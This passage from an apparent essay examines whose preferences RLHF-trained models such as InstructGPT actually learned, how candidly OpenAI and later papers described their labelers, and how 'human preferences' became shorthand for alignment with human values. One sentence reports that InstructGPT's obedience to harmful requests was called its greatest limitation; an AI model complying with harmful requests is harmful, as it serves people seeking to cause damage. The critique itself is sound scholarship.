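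A wider range of labelers can also fail to help if the answers they choose from are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of someone who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model produces only secular replies, labelers can't express a preference for a religious one, however carefully the developer has chosen them.

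Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose among a default reply from one of Meta's models and three replies the researchers had prepared, one balanced and two leaning opposite ways, for example towards tradition and towards secular reasoning. People's choices centred on the balanced replies but spread widely in all five countries. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their replies leaned towards secular values and personal freedom. The preferences of 41% of participants fell within the models' range. The rest preferred replies that were, on average, more traditional or more concerned with security than even the closest model's.

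The 41% is approximate because a version of GPT-4o classified the models' replies, and it agreed with the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time. PRISM had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues tried several training methods on PRISM's prompts and replies, but none taught a model to favour traditional or security-minded answers, because the replies contained too few examples. Asking a single model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" worked much better than collecting replies from 21 models.

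OpenAI's labelers likewise ranked answers written by OpenAI's models, most of which had learned by imitating answers from the same team. Hiring a representative sample of the public to do the ranking would have changed which answers ranked highest, but it would have had less effect on which answers were available to rank.

### Whose views do recent models match?

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) made the most detailed recent comparison in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. They asked each question 20 times and compared each model's most common answer with the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. Earlier studies had mostly compared models with whole countries, while this one also recorded 15 personal characteristics.

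The models were a better match for richer and more educated people and for people in more Western countries. Occupation and religion also made a difference. A person's country predicted how well the models matched them about as accurately as all 15 characteristics combined, and using both gave the most accurate predictions. A model that matches Germans well overall may therefore still match some Germans better than others.

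Average scores ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7, where 1 would mean identical answers. This gap doesn't show that Claude is much more representative, because the score depends on how far apart two answers are on the scale, which favours cautious answers. On an 11-point scale, a model that always chose the midpoint would never score below about 0.55 with any respondent. The researchers also asked all the questions in English. Comparing one model's scores across groups of people is more informative, and the results broadly agree with what Santurkar and colleagues found for income and education in the United States.

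Wightman and colleagues measured how well finished models matched people, so their results can't separate the influence of labelers from that of internet text or company policy. Comparing models from different developers gives some indication. In 2026 *The Economist* asked 25 models whether people who become very rich usually deserve their success, according to excerpts in the blog post *More biases of AI models* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026). Grok mostly agreed, ChatGPT partly agreed, Claude partly disagreed and DeepSeek disagreed. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that found that models tend to reflect the outlook of the companies and countries that built them. If so, when models reflect views other than their labelers', those views may often be their developers'. But developers also choose the labelers and the training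 text, so the pattern doesn't show which of these choices matters most.

### Are the labels preferences at all?

All these comparisons assume that a person who rates an answer has a view about it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt this is always true. They draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or made up an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. If some labels were produced this way, the question of whose preferences a model learned has no good answer for that part of the data.

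Their clearest evidence comes from people who judged the same thing more than once. One PRISM participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are, one person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. When PluriHarms participants rated two requests that the researchers considered equivalent, their ratings differed by 15 points or less in 71% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%.

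Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that such inconsistency changes what a model would learn. They report that for 18.6% of prompts, filtering out the less consistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, so the inconsistency did not cancel out.

The problem with the 18.6% is how the researchers defined "inconsistent". They measured how much each person's ratings varied across *different* requests on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, relative to how much that person's ratings varied in general. They did not ask annotators the same question twice. Someone who rates a mild privacy question at 10 and a plan to stalk a neighbour at 95 has sensible views, but counts as less consistent than someone who rates both at 90. Elsewhere in the paper,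 Ghafouri and colleagues themselves treat a graphic request about abusing a cat as properly more harmful than a milder one, yet an annotator who drew that distinction would look more inconsistent on their measure.

The filter may therefore have removed people who make finer distinctions or are more lenient, along with people who have no real view. The appendix gives another reason for doubt. In simulated panels of five, verdicts flipped on 17 prompts when panels were drawn only from the more consistent half of annotators, but also on 11 prompts when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%, or report how many verdicts would flip if they split the annotators at random. The simulation does show that the majority's verdict depends on who is on the panel, but that would be equally true if everyone had firm preferences.

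The repeated ratings are harder to dismiss, though they don't all show an absence of preference. PRISM participants rated replies side by side, so they could reasonably give the same greeting a lower score when it appeared next to a better one. Kirk and colleagues had also warned that a 100-point scale adds noise. Choosing between two answers, as RLHF labelers usually do, is easier than scoring one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, as in many of the comparisons between InstructGPT and GPT-3. Their doubts matter more for close or value-laden choices, where we can't tell from a single label whether the labeler had a firm preference or was guessing.

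## How candid were these statements?

Researchers can be open about whose judgements they trained on even if they chose those people badly. Four tests help to judge how open the founding papers were:

- Do the researchers name the people whose preferences they are training toward?
- Do they name them in the title or abstract, or only deeper in the text?
- Does the procedure favour the people they name?
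- Do they acknowledge the people they left out?

The table compares the most prominent wording in the four main papers with the detailed wording and with what the researchers did.

| Paper | Headline wording | Detailed wording | Target in practice | Who judged success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | "(non-expert) human preferences" | One "human overseer"; contractors with a written guide; the authors for new behaviours | Goals chosen by the researchers, most of them restating an existing score | The hidden score, or people watching the result |
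| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | "Human preferences" | Written instructions and about 100 comparisons by the authors | Meant to be the researchers' standard; for summaries, largely the labelers' own | Labelers from the same company; the authors checked accuracy |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | "Human feedback" | Summaries as good as possible "according to our judgments" | The researchers' standard | Labelers trained to agree with the researchers |
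| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | "User intent", then "human intent" | "Mostly our labelers and researchers" | What users seemed to want, as labelers judged it under the researchers' rules | The training labelers, and others from the same vendors |

All four papers have "human" in the title, but the titles don't specify which humans. Titles are short, so the abstracts are a fairer test. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues came closest to naming a group there, with "(non-expert)", but the same abstract also describes new behaviours that the authors themselves had taught. Ouyang and colleagues mention labelers in their abstract as the people who wrote some of the prompts and demonstrated good answers. But they give their main result, that InstructGPT's outputs "are preferred" to GPT-3's, without saying who preferred them. They specify in the introduction that it was labelers.

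The 2020 summarization paper's stated target matched its procedure most closely. The researchers said they were training toward their own judgement, and they built a hiring and training process to achieve that. The 2019 study's procedure failed to deliver what the researchers wanted, and OpenAI acknowledged this in the first sentence of its announcement.

Acknowledging who was left out matters a great deal for a commercial language model and hardly at all for Pong. Ouyang and colleagues did this most thoroughly, listing customers' end users and the wider public among the people their process did not represent. Their paper also had the widest gap between its headline claim and its details.

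### One paper, two versions

Ouyang and colleagues posted their paper as a preprint on 4 March 2022 and published a shorter version later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The preprint's main discussion includes a section called "Who are we aligning to?", which they moved to Appendix G.2 for the conference version. That appendix is in a separate file, so anyone who downloads only the conference paper gets just a reference to the section.

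The obvious innocent explanation is lack of space. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2022) allowed nine pages of content at submission and ten in the final version, excluding references and a compulsory checklist. Appendices didn't count either, according to NeurIPS's *FAQ*. The published InstructGPT paper runs onto its tenth page, and the section on whom the researchers were aligning to, at roughly 650 words, would have taken up about a page. The researchers also moved their list of open questions and most of their sample outputs to the appendix, so they were not singling out an awkward topic.

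The conference version also keeps the main admission. Its introduction still limits the claim to "a specific group of people", and its limitations section still describes the labelers as unrepresentative. On the last page of the main text, the researchers call the question of whom the models are aligned to "extremely important" and refer readers to the appendix. This is an odd way to treat such a question, since NeurIPS let reviewers choose whether to look at appendices.

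Several more specific disclosures also disappeared from the main text:

- The preprint's main text names OpenAI and its customers among those whose preferences shaped the model. The conference introduction names only labelers and researchers.
- The preprint warns that labelers might misread what a user intended, since they had not written the prompts. The conference version's section on evaluation omits this.
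- In the preprint, the researchers say they told labelers to put helpfulness first in training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The main text of the conference version does not mention the switch.

A fourth change concerns how the paper describes the rate at which labelers agreed with each other, about 73%. In the preprint's methods section, Ouyang and colleagues call this rate "quite high", but in the section on whom they were aligning to, they use it to show that labelers disagreed "on many examples". Both descriptions are defensible, since 73% is high for such a varied task but still leaves more than a quarter of comparisons in dispute. The main text of the conference version includes only the favourable description.

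The conference version also replaces "customers" with "users" in several places. The test prompts, for instance, come from "held-out customers" in the March version and "held-out users" in the autumn one. The change may be only stylistic, but it affects how one reads "user intent". Most readers probably picture a user as a person chatting with a model, but these users were OpenAI's API customers.

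Anonymity may explain some of the edits. Reviewers at NeurIPS were not supposed to know who had written a paper, and the rule covered appendices too. That is probably why the abstract changed from "the OpenAI API" to "a language model API", and why the appendix no longer contains the remark that aligning to the researchers meant aligning "by proxy" to OpenAI. The appendix also omits the admission that OpenAI's employees had seeded the waitlist for the API. Anonymity explains that omission less well, because the researchers could have written "our employees", just as they still wrote "our customers". They could also have restored both passages once the paper was accepted and their names were on it, though perhaps nobody thought to.

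The two versions are easy to confuse. Coyne cites the conference version, but the passage he quotes includes the remark about OpenAI, which is in the preprint and not in the conference appendix.

The page limit cannot explain why "user intent" and "human intent" appear in the abstract without any mention of who judged that intent, because the abstract's wording is the same in both versions apart from the name of the API.

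### What OpenAI told its customers

On 27 January 2022, five weeks before the preprint, OpenAI announced the InstructGPT models in a blog post and made them the default models on its API. The post was in some respects clearer than the paper, even though a company has obvious reasons to be vaguer in a product announcement.

Near the top, OpenAI wrote that "our labelers prefer" the new models' outputs. The paper's abstract, by contrast, does not identify the judges. Further down, under the heading "Generalizing to broader preferences", OpenAI named the labelers and "us researchers" as the people whose preferences the models followed. It said the researchers had exerted their influence through written instructions, direct feedback on specific examples and informal conversations. It added that customers and the preferences implicit in its API policies also had an effect. The paper's list does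 not include the policies. OpenAI did not explain how they influenced training, but rules about what customers may build would presumably affect which prompts customers send.

In the post, OpenAI also said that the process did not guarantee alignment with any broader group, and that the models were biased towards the cultural values of English speakers. The paper's main discussion makes the weaker point that the labelers mostly spoke English and that nearly all the data was in English.

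OpenAI's post opens by saying that GPT-3 models "aren't aligned with their users" and that OpenAI used RLHF to make its models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned". A customer reading this would naturally conclude that the new models were more aligned with users. But OpenAI's evidence was that labelers preferred the new models' outputs. By the end, the post makes a larger claim, that alignment "with human intentions" has improved significantly.

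The claim about users is probably true in an ordinary sense. GPT-3 often failed to attempt what a customer had asked for, and a model that attempts it is closer to what the customer wants, no matter who judges. The claim is weaker when two competent answers differ in tone, caution or politics, because OpenAI had only the labelers' judgment of which one users would want. Readers could work this out from the post, but only by connecting its opening with a much later section.

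### What is a labeler for?

Coyne distinguishes three roles for labelers, which help in comparing the papers' statements with their procedures. The roles differ in what reason a developer has to change a model when a labeler disagrees with the developer about an output.

If labelers are an *extension* of the designers, there is no such reason, because a labeler who answers differently from them has made a mistake, and the designers are free to overrule her.

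If labelers supply evidence, designers who ignored a labeler's disagreement would be reasoning badly, because it may suggest that a statement is false or that people in the labeler's community would find it offensive.

If labelers have *authority*, their choice gives designers a reason to act whether or not it is correct, just as a vote counts because of who cast it. Coyne doesn't think anyone gains this authority simply by being hired to label. He suggests that a group might gain some if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. He calls such a group a "mini-legislature".

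Coyne argues that labelers could have authority over a company that hires them and designs their task, just as governments create independent agencies and then keep their distance. The comparison is reasonable, but a developer would have to give up much of its control to follow it. For the 2020 and 2022 papers, OpenAI researchers wrote the instructions, ruled on hard cases and selected the workers.

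Coyne shows how these roles affect the wording of questions and the way answers are combined. "Which best fits company policy?" is a question for labelers acting as an extension of the designers, while "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" is for labelers whose answers serve as evidence. Asking whether a system should be able to produce an output invites labelers to use authority. When labelers stand in for the designers, a developer can keep the majority's answer and treat the rest as noise, but when the aim is to learn what a community thinks, a 60–40 split is itself the finding and needs to be recorded.

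Evidence and authority can go together. A jury's verdict, for example, may bind people both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random. Coyne thinks extension and authority can't be combined, because screening labelers for agreement with the designers removes the independence that would give their choices any authority.

### How Coyne classes the papers

Coyne classes the OpenAI papers of 2019, 2020 and 2022 as extension. He puts two papers by other laboratories under evidence, including one from Anthropic, whose crowdworkers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. His examples of authority come from less famous work, such as "jury learning", a 2022 method in which a developer chooses which groups decide a contested case and in what proportions. This authority is limited, since the developer still picks the jury. He does not discuss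 the 2017 paper, but it would fit extension well because its contractors worked from a guide to what counted as good play.

He then describes three ways in which a project can go wrong by being unclear about the role of its labelers.

He complains that InstructGPT's screening test is self-defeating, meaning that parts of the procedure work against each other. Another developer might recruit people who experience different kinds of harm and then average their answers, which would lose the variety it recruited them for.

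*Fragmentation*, the mixture of standards that results from vague instructions, is a form of self-defeat.

*Misattribution* is the most directly relevant to candour. It covers public descriptions that contradict themselves or conflict with the procedure. Blame can then seem to pass to labelers. Coyne suggests calling this "responsibility laundering", adapting what Rubel, Castro and Pham called "agency laundering".

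On this account, using labelers as an extension is not dishonest. Coyne thinks it is right for matters where a company is entitled to decide how its product talks, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. It also makes clear who is responsible. He would use evidence for a medication dose or for what a community finds offensive, and authority for whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy. He therefore recommends different procedures for different qualities instead of one overall ranking.

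Besides costing money, that advice requires someone to decide how much each quality counts when two conflict, as Coyne acknowledges. He answers that the three roles apply to this question too. That is true, but the same problem then arises in deciding how much each quality counts. If representatives of the public judged harm but the company alone decided how much harm mattered, the company would still make the final decision.

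### Does InstructGPT fit his description?

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension mainly because Ouyang and colleagues write that they are aligning to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". This is one of four caveats in a list. Coyne quotes only this one and takes it as a direct statement of their aim. The full section describes the researchers as one influence among several.

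The labelers' task doesn't fit extension neatly either, because a labeler's guess about what the writer of a prompt wanted is evidence about another person's mind. Coyne's exception for designers who prefer to follow somebody else's view could cover this, but he adds that such designers should choose labelers who are good at detecting what that other person wants. OpenAI compared candidates' rankings with the researchers', when it could have asked some customers what they had meant by their prompts and hired the candidates who guessed best.

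The check with held-out labelers also makes more sense if the researchers hoped the model would please people outside the project. If only their own judgement had mattered, the natural test would have been to grade the outputs themselves. The researchers in the 2020 study also treated labelers' choices as evidence when they accepted the labelers' surprising verdict on news summaries instead of overruling it.

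Coyne could have strengthened his case by citing the switch in priorities between training and evaluation. In judging how much a user's wishes should count, the labelers were plainly an extension of the researchers.

For InstructGPT, labelers seem to have given evidence about what users wanted, and the researchers decided what to do with it when it conflicted with other goals. Ouyang and colleagues describe roughly this arrangement themselves. Coyne does not accuse them by name of misattribution, although he remarks that self-defeating procedures will often be misdescribed too. The charge would be hard to sustain because, in the detailed section, the researchers say they had some of the control and name their employer.

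The charge that the wording shifted responsibility is easier to make against the abstract by Ouyang and colleagues, which mentions only users and humans in general. That wording would shift responsibility, if at all, to users rather than labelers, since a developer whose model is "aligned with user intent" could say that the user asked for the harmful output. Ouyang and colleagues did not make that excuse, and called the model's obedience to harmful requests perhaps its greatest limitation.

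### The case for and against

The best argument that the InstructGPT paper was candid is that Ouyang and colleagues disclosed so much voluntarily. For papers that used paid workers, the NeurIPS checklist covered the instructions, any risks to participants and the hourly wage, but not whose preferences the workers represented. The preprint had already addressed that question and included unflattering details, such as the waitlist seeded with employees and the possibility that a customer might want to keep people hooked. The conference version also thanked 39 labelers by name. It omitted what OpenAI paid them, the one item on the checklist that might have helped readers judge the labelers' position.

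These disclosures were also specific enough that much of the criticism of InstructGPT's target, including Coyne's, relies on them. The paper presents this information under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", which suggests that no one was trying to hide it.

The case against calling these statements candid rests on the word "aligned", which is incomplete by itself because a model has to be aligned with someone. In the abstract, Ouyang and colleagues complete it with "their users", "user intent" and "human intent", and mention the people who made the judgements only as a source of data. Nothing in the abstract suggests that the question of whom to align with is complicated, though "user intent, as judged by our labelers" would have added only five words.

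The paper was of interest well beyond specialists, and readers from outside the field had no reason to suspect that "user intent" in the abstract meant a freelancer's reading of a stranger's prompt. Still, one can defend the abstract's wording as modest. The researchers claim to show "an avenue" for aligning models with user intent and call their results a "promising direction", and neither phrase says that they have achieved that alignment. Abstracts also have to simplify, and specialists in 2022 would have known that the "human feedback" came from hired labelers.

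The researchers do not seem to have been concealing anything, since the limit is on the second page of both versions. They described whom they had aligned the model to carefully when that was the subject, but carelessly when summarizing their results.

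## How did training on feedback come to be described as alignment with human values?

In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues said that InstructGPT was aligned to the preferences of a specific group, not to any broader notion of human values. Later writers have mostly described the same kind of training as alignment with human preferences, and some present it as a way to keep AI systems consistent with human values. These broader phrases were already common before the loosely worded InstructGPT abstract, and Ouyang and colleagues themselves remarked that the literature often framed alignment in terms of "human preferences" or "human values". Their paper added a practical way to measure alignment and an argument that alignment was inexpensive.

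### Alignment as labelers' approval

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the definition of alignment had "historically been a vague and confusing topic". For practical purposes, they called a model aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless, a definition similar to one in an earlier paper by Askell and colleagues. They could not measure honesty directly because they could not tell what the model believed, so they tested whether its statements were true. But their main measure was how often labelers preferred a model's outputs.

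With this measure, a team could report progress on alignment as a win rate, and other teams could try to beat it. But readers can't tell from the win rate alone who did the judging, so they can easily forget that it came from about forty contractors.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, argue that "alignment" has no fixed meaning, so people with different aims can support it. They want researchers to specify which behaviours they are trying to align and who defines them. The InstructGPT paper does fairly well by that standard, because it gives its criteria and identifies the people who applied them. However, later researchers could keep the word "alignment" while changing both the criteria and the judges.

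Some early readers left the people who judged the model's outputs out of their accounts altogether. One enthusiastic forum post presented InstructGPT as a first success in *outer alignment*, which means getting the training objective right. It conceded that RLHF did nothing about *inner alignment*, the separate problem of whether the trained model pursues that objective. As evidence of success, the post cited InstructGPT's greater truthfulness and fewer made-up facts. It also reproduced OpenAI's warning about whose preferences to follow, but classed it as irrelevant.

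Whose preferences a model is trained to satisfy matters little for made-up facts, since hardly any user wants invented facts in a summary. On tasks such as summarizing a given text, InstructGPT added information that wasn't in the source 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But outer alignment covers the whole objective, and whether to reward a blunt answer over a tactful one depends on whom the model is supposed to please.

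Some early writing did acknowledge that people's preferences differ. The blog post *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* mentioned "the obvious alignment angle" and then immediately explained why people interested only in capabilities should care. But its list of promising research directions included ways to model diverse or conflicting feedback.

### What alignment cost

Reinforcement learning initially made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", a term alignment researchers already used for whatever a developer gives up to align a system. They worried that developers might reject a technique with a high tax and prefer unaligned models.

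"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports that training the model to score well with the reward model made it worse at some standard language tests. Mixing in training on ordinary text recovered much of the lost performance without making labelers like the outputs less. The model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but still did worse on translation and two reading tests.

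They also argued that alignment was cheap compared with *pretraining*, the initial training on a huge body of text. They measured computation in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is a day's work for a machine doing a thousand trillion operations per second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 of these units. Teaching the largest model to imitate labelers' answers took 4.9, and the reinforcement learning took 60. Together that is

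(4.9 + 60) / 3,640 ≈ 1.8%

of the pretraining computation. Yet labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for the tasks their customers brought, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models.

This is a strong argument for using the technique. It also makes it easy to think of alignment as something a developer can get more of by spending more, without asking whose preferences are being satisfied. Training the model to please a different forty people would presumably have taken about the same amount of computation. The cost was low partly because of the choice of target, since OpenAI hired a small team and usually paid for only one opinion per comparison. Finding out what a large and varied public wanted would have cost more. The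 1.8% covers only computation for the final training runs. Ouyang and colleagues said that collecting the data was also cheap relative to training GPT-3, but they gave no figure.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a family of Meta models, said the same stage could require "significant costs in compute and human annotation". The two accounts are compatible, because the stage can cost little compared with pretraining and still cost more than most university groups can afford. Meta also bought over 1.4 million comparisons as feedback.

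In a footnote, Ouyang and colleagues distinguished their work from the routine training of models on human data to suit a company's needs. They said their purpose was different because they were trying to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. But a company that used the same procedure only to improve its product could also call the result alignment, and an outsider would have trouble telling the difference.

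### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, bringing RLHF to a much wider audience. The announcement (OpenAI, 2022) did not use the word "alignment" or the phrases "human values" or "human preferences". OpenAI wrote that the training data came from "human AI trainers", and that ChatGPT was often too wordy partly because "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive".

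The trainers' job differed somewhat from that of InstructGPT's labelers. They wrote example conversations by playing both the user and the assistant, so they knew what the invented user meant. They also ranked alternative replies from conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot. This way, they had to guess less about strangers' intentions, but their idea of a user took the place of real users. OpenAI also mixed in the InstructGPT data. It did not say in the announcement who the trainers were or how it chose them.

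Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the target in several ways. According to the abstract, alignment training improved the model's "adherence to desired behavior", but the abstract did not specify who desired it. The main text said that RLHF produced responses "better aligned with the user's intent". In its discussion of bias, OpenAI said it wanted default behaviour to reflect "a wide swath of users' values", to allow customization within limits, and to get public input on those limits.

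The evidence about user intent came from labelers. OpenAI took 5,214 prompts from users of ChatGPT and the API and asked labelers which response the user would have wanted. The labelers chose GPT-4's response over GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of prompts. The question was well suited to the claim, but as with InstructGPT, the labelers had to guess what users wanted.

OpenAI was more exact in the system card, a safety document published with the GPT-4 report, where it wrote that the reward model predicts "the average labeler's preference". It also admitted that it had designed and tested its safety measures mostly in English and from a "US-centric point of view". But OpenAI withheld details of how it built its datasets, citing competition and safety, so readers could learn less about GPT-4's labelers than about InstructGPT's.

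The system card also shows that, on some prompts, OpenAI's written policy took priority over what the reward model had learned from labelers. OpenAI had GPT-4 itself classify each response to these prompts according to a written rubric, for instance as a refusal in the desired style or as disallowed content, and used the classification to adjust the reward. OpenAI said it rewrote some of the reward model's training data that conflicted with these rules, and weighted the rules to overcome "undesired preferences" in the reward model. Those preferences had come from labelers' rankings, or from the reward model's mistakes in learning them.

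### "Human preferences" as a kind of data

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. They ran backwards the idealized relation in which training multiplies a model's odds by exp(gap/β). If the odds have changed by a known factor, the gap in scores must be β times the logarithm of that factor. They could therefore replace the scores in the usual loss with the model's own probabilities:

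loss = −log σ(β log[π(winner)/π₀(winner)] − β log[π(loser)/π₀(loser)]),

where π is the probability from the model in training and π₀ is the probability from the starting model. Reducing the loss makes winning outputs more likely relative to losing ones. Training adjusts a pair more strongly when the model currently ranks it the wrong way round.

The formula requires a winner and a loser but no information about who chose them. Rafailov and colleagues say their method can "align with human preferences", and describe the preferences used in such training as representing what "humans find safe and helpful". Their three experiments drew on very different sources:

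- **Film reviews.** A program that classifies text as positive or negative supplied the preferences, so no person compared anything.
- **Reddit summaries.** Rafailov and colleagues reused the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected from labelers trained to agree with OpenAI's researchers.
- **Dialogue.** They used a public dataset from Anthropic in which crowdworkers had compared an assistant's replies.

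GPT-4 was the main judge of the last two. Rafailov and colleagues checked its choices between summaries against those of human volunteers. In comparisons of their method with the standard one, GPT-4 agreed with a volunteer 67% of the time and two volunteers agreed with each other 65%, so GPT-4 was a reasonable substitute for one more volunteer. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 using its labelers and rules, so some of their preferences may have affected the test results as well.

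An algorithm for learning from comparisons should work with anyone's comparisons, so none of this is a flaw in the mathematics. The film experiment used a program because the researchers needed a known answer to check against. But reusing data makes it easy to lose track of the original target. Stiennon and colleagues collected choices to fit their own standard, and three years later the same choices appeared in another paper simply as "human preferences".

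Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argue in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that RLHF inherited from economics and decision theory the assumption that people's preferences can be measured and combined into a single number, but not the long dispute over whether that is possible. A formula can predict choices well without being a true account of the mind, as the Bradley-Terry model often does. That is a good reason to use the formula to predict a labeler's picks, but it doesn't justify treating the predictions as the preferences of people in general.

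Touvron and colleagues also write of "alignment with human preferences" in their introduction to Llama 2. They describe their data as "empirically sampled human preferences" but later as comparisons by "humans applying our specified guidelines", and the appendix shows that these annotators were selected through four tests. One test had 31 questions about the quality of responses, which members of Meta's team had answered first. To pass, a candidate had to agree "with our preferences" on at least 27 (87%). OpenAI's cutoff for InstructGPT had been 75%, though the tests may have differed in difficulty.

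Touvron and colleagues also excluded every safety comparison in which the labeler preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. They explained that they believed safer responses would also be "better/preferred by humans". This rule is sensible for building a safe product, but it is circular as a description of human preferences because it removes the choices of people who preferred the unsafe response.

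Meta also pooled its comparisons with public datasets from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. The paper's table of "human preference data" includes a dataset labeled "Synthetic GPT-J" and over a million comparisons from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The people behind these comparisons had followed various instructions or none. Pooling them may well have made the reward model more robust, as Touvron and colleagues hoped, but the model no longer learned the preferences of any one group.

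### How recent surveys tell it

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 mostly leave out the labelers when they describe training on preferences. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) says that direct preference optimization trains a model on "user preferences", and in the next sentence calls the result "human preference alignment". The choices in the usual datasets come from neither users nor a sample of humanity. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the phrase "to satisfy human preferences".

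*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) presents the papers of 2017, 2020 and 2022 as successive demonstrations that a model can learn a reward function "from human preferences", first in games and simulated robotics, then in summarization and finally across many tasks. This account is accurate about the algorithm but misleading about what the training targeted, since the labelers had a different job in each study.

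Papers tend to imply the further step to human values rather than state it. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) describes keeping models "consistent with human values" as a core issue in AI safety, then lists RLHF, which uses "preference data", among the main current techniques. Both statements are correct, but together they may lead a reader to conclude that a model trained on contractors' choices has acquired human values, although nobody has claimed that outright. Legal writers now describe the method in similar terms. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls RLHF "the foundational technique of the current era in AI alignment" and describes it as a way of incorporating human preferences into a model's outputs.

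*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that researchers working on value alignment rarely try to define values. They default to ready-made lists, such as "helpful, honest and harmless", and seldom check whether their datasets reflect those values. The criticism applies better to the surveys than to Ouyang and colleagues, who used that list but added an explicit disclaimer.

The table sets out the wording by date. For the surveys, the last column covers only their accounts of the training method.

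| Date | Source | Phrase for the target | Are the judges identified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | "User intent", "human intent" | Yes, in the introduction and discussion |
| November 2022 | OpenAI, on ChatGPT | None | Only as "human AI trainers" |
| March 2023 | OpenAI, on GPT-4 | "The user's intent", "desired behavior" | As "the average labeler", in the system card |
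| May 2023 | Rafailov and colleagues | "Human preferences" | The datasets are, but not the people |
| July 2023 | Touvron and colleagues | "Human preferences" | Yes, in the methods and appendix |
| January 2025 | *Foundations of Large Language Models* | "User preferences", "human preference alignment" | No |
| March 2025 | *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* | "Human preferences" | No |
| May 2026 | *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* | "Human preferences" | No |
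| September 2026 | *Do LLMs Have Values?* | "Human values" | No |

### Did the InstructGPT paper cause the change?

The InstructGPT paper influenced OpenAI's later wording. The GPT-4 report cites it when claiming that the new model is better at following "user intent". Outside OpenAI, the phrase "human preferences" caught on instead. It appears in the titles of the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues and the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues. Rafailov and colleagues trace the training procedure they describe back to the 2019 paper. Touvron and colleagues took their loss function from the InstructGPT paper but did not adopt its description of the target.

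The method's name may be a simpler explanation. In "reinforcement learning from human feedback", "human" means that the reward comes from people rather than from a hand-written formula. As in "human error", the word describes the kind of source and doesn't refer to humanity as a whole, but someone new to the field could easily think it does. That misreading would account for the phrase "human preferences", though not for the step from preferences to values.

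Marketing is another possible explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. In January 2022 OpenAI presented InstructGPT to its customers as an application of its alignment research. Twelve days before the launch of ChatGPT, Scale AI (2022), which had supplied some of InstructGPT's labelers, published an article describing RLHF as a way to "improve alignment by mimicking human preference". Scale sold labeling, so it had an interest in making labelers' work sound important, although the article also explained that freelancers and Scale's own recruits had produced the data. On launch day VentureBeat quoted another Scale post saying that RLHF helped "better align language models with human instructions". But OpenAI's ChatGPT announcement, probably the most widely read of these texts, contained no such claim.

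The InstructGPT paper probably strengthened an existing habit. It showed that RLHF worked on a commercial product, at low cost and with a measurable result, which gave people a reason to treat the technique as the standard way to align a model. They could then describe the result with whatever phrase they already used for alignment, and many of those phrases referred to humans in general.

These texts show which wording came first and who cited whom, but not why a writer chose a phrase. They are also only a handful of prominent examples from a very large literature. A better test would count the phrases in thousands of papers from before and after March 2022, and check whether papers that cite InstructGPT make broader claims than similar papers that cite only the earlier work. Even then, it would be hard to separate InstructGPT's influence from ChatGPT's, since they appeared within nine months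 of each other.

### Is satisfying one group a legitimate first step?

Ouyang and colleagues aimed to align a model to only one reference group. This is a reasonable way to do engineering, because a method that can't satisfy forty people whom the researchers can question every day has little chance of satisfying millions of strangers. They also argued that working on models already in use quickly shows which techniques succeed, but conceded that it does not address problems that would arise only with systems more capable than people.

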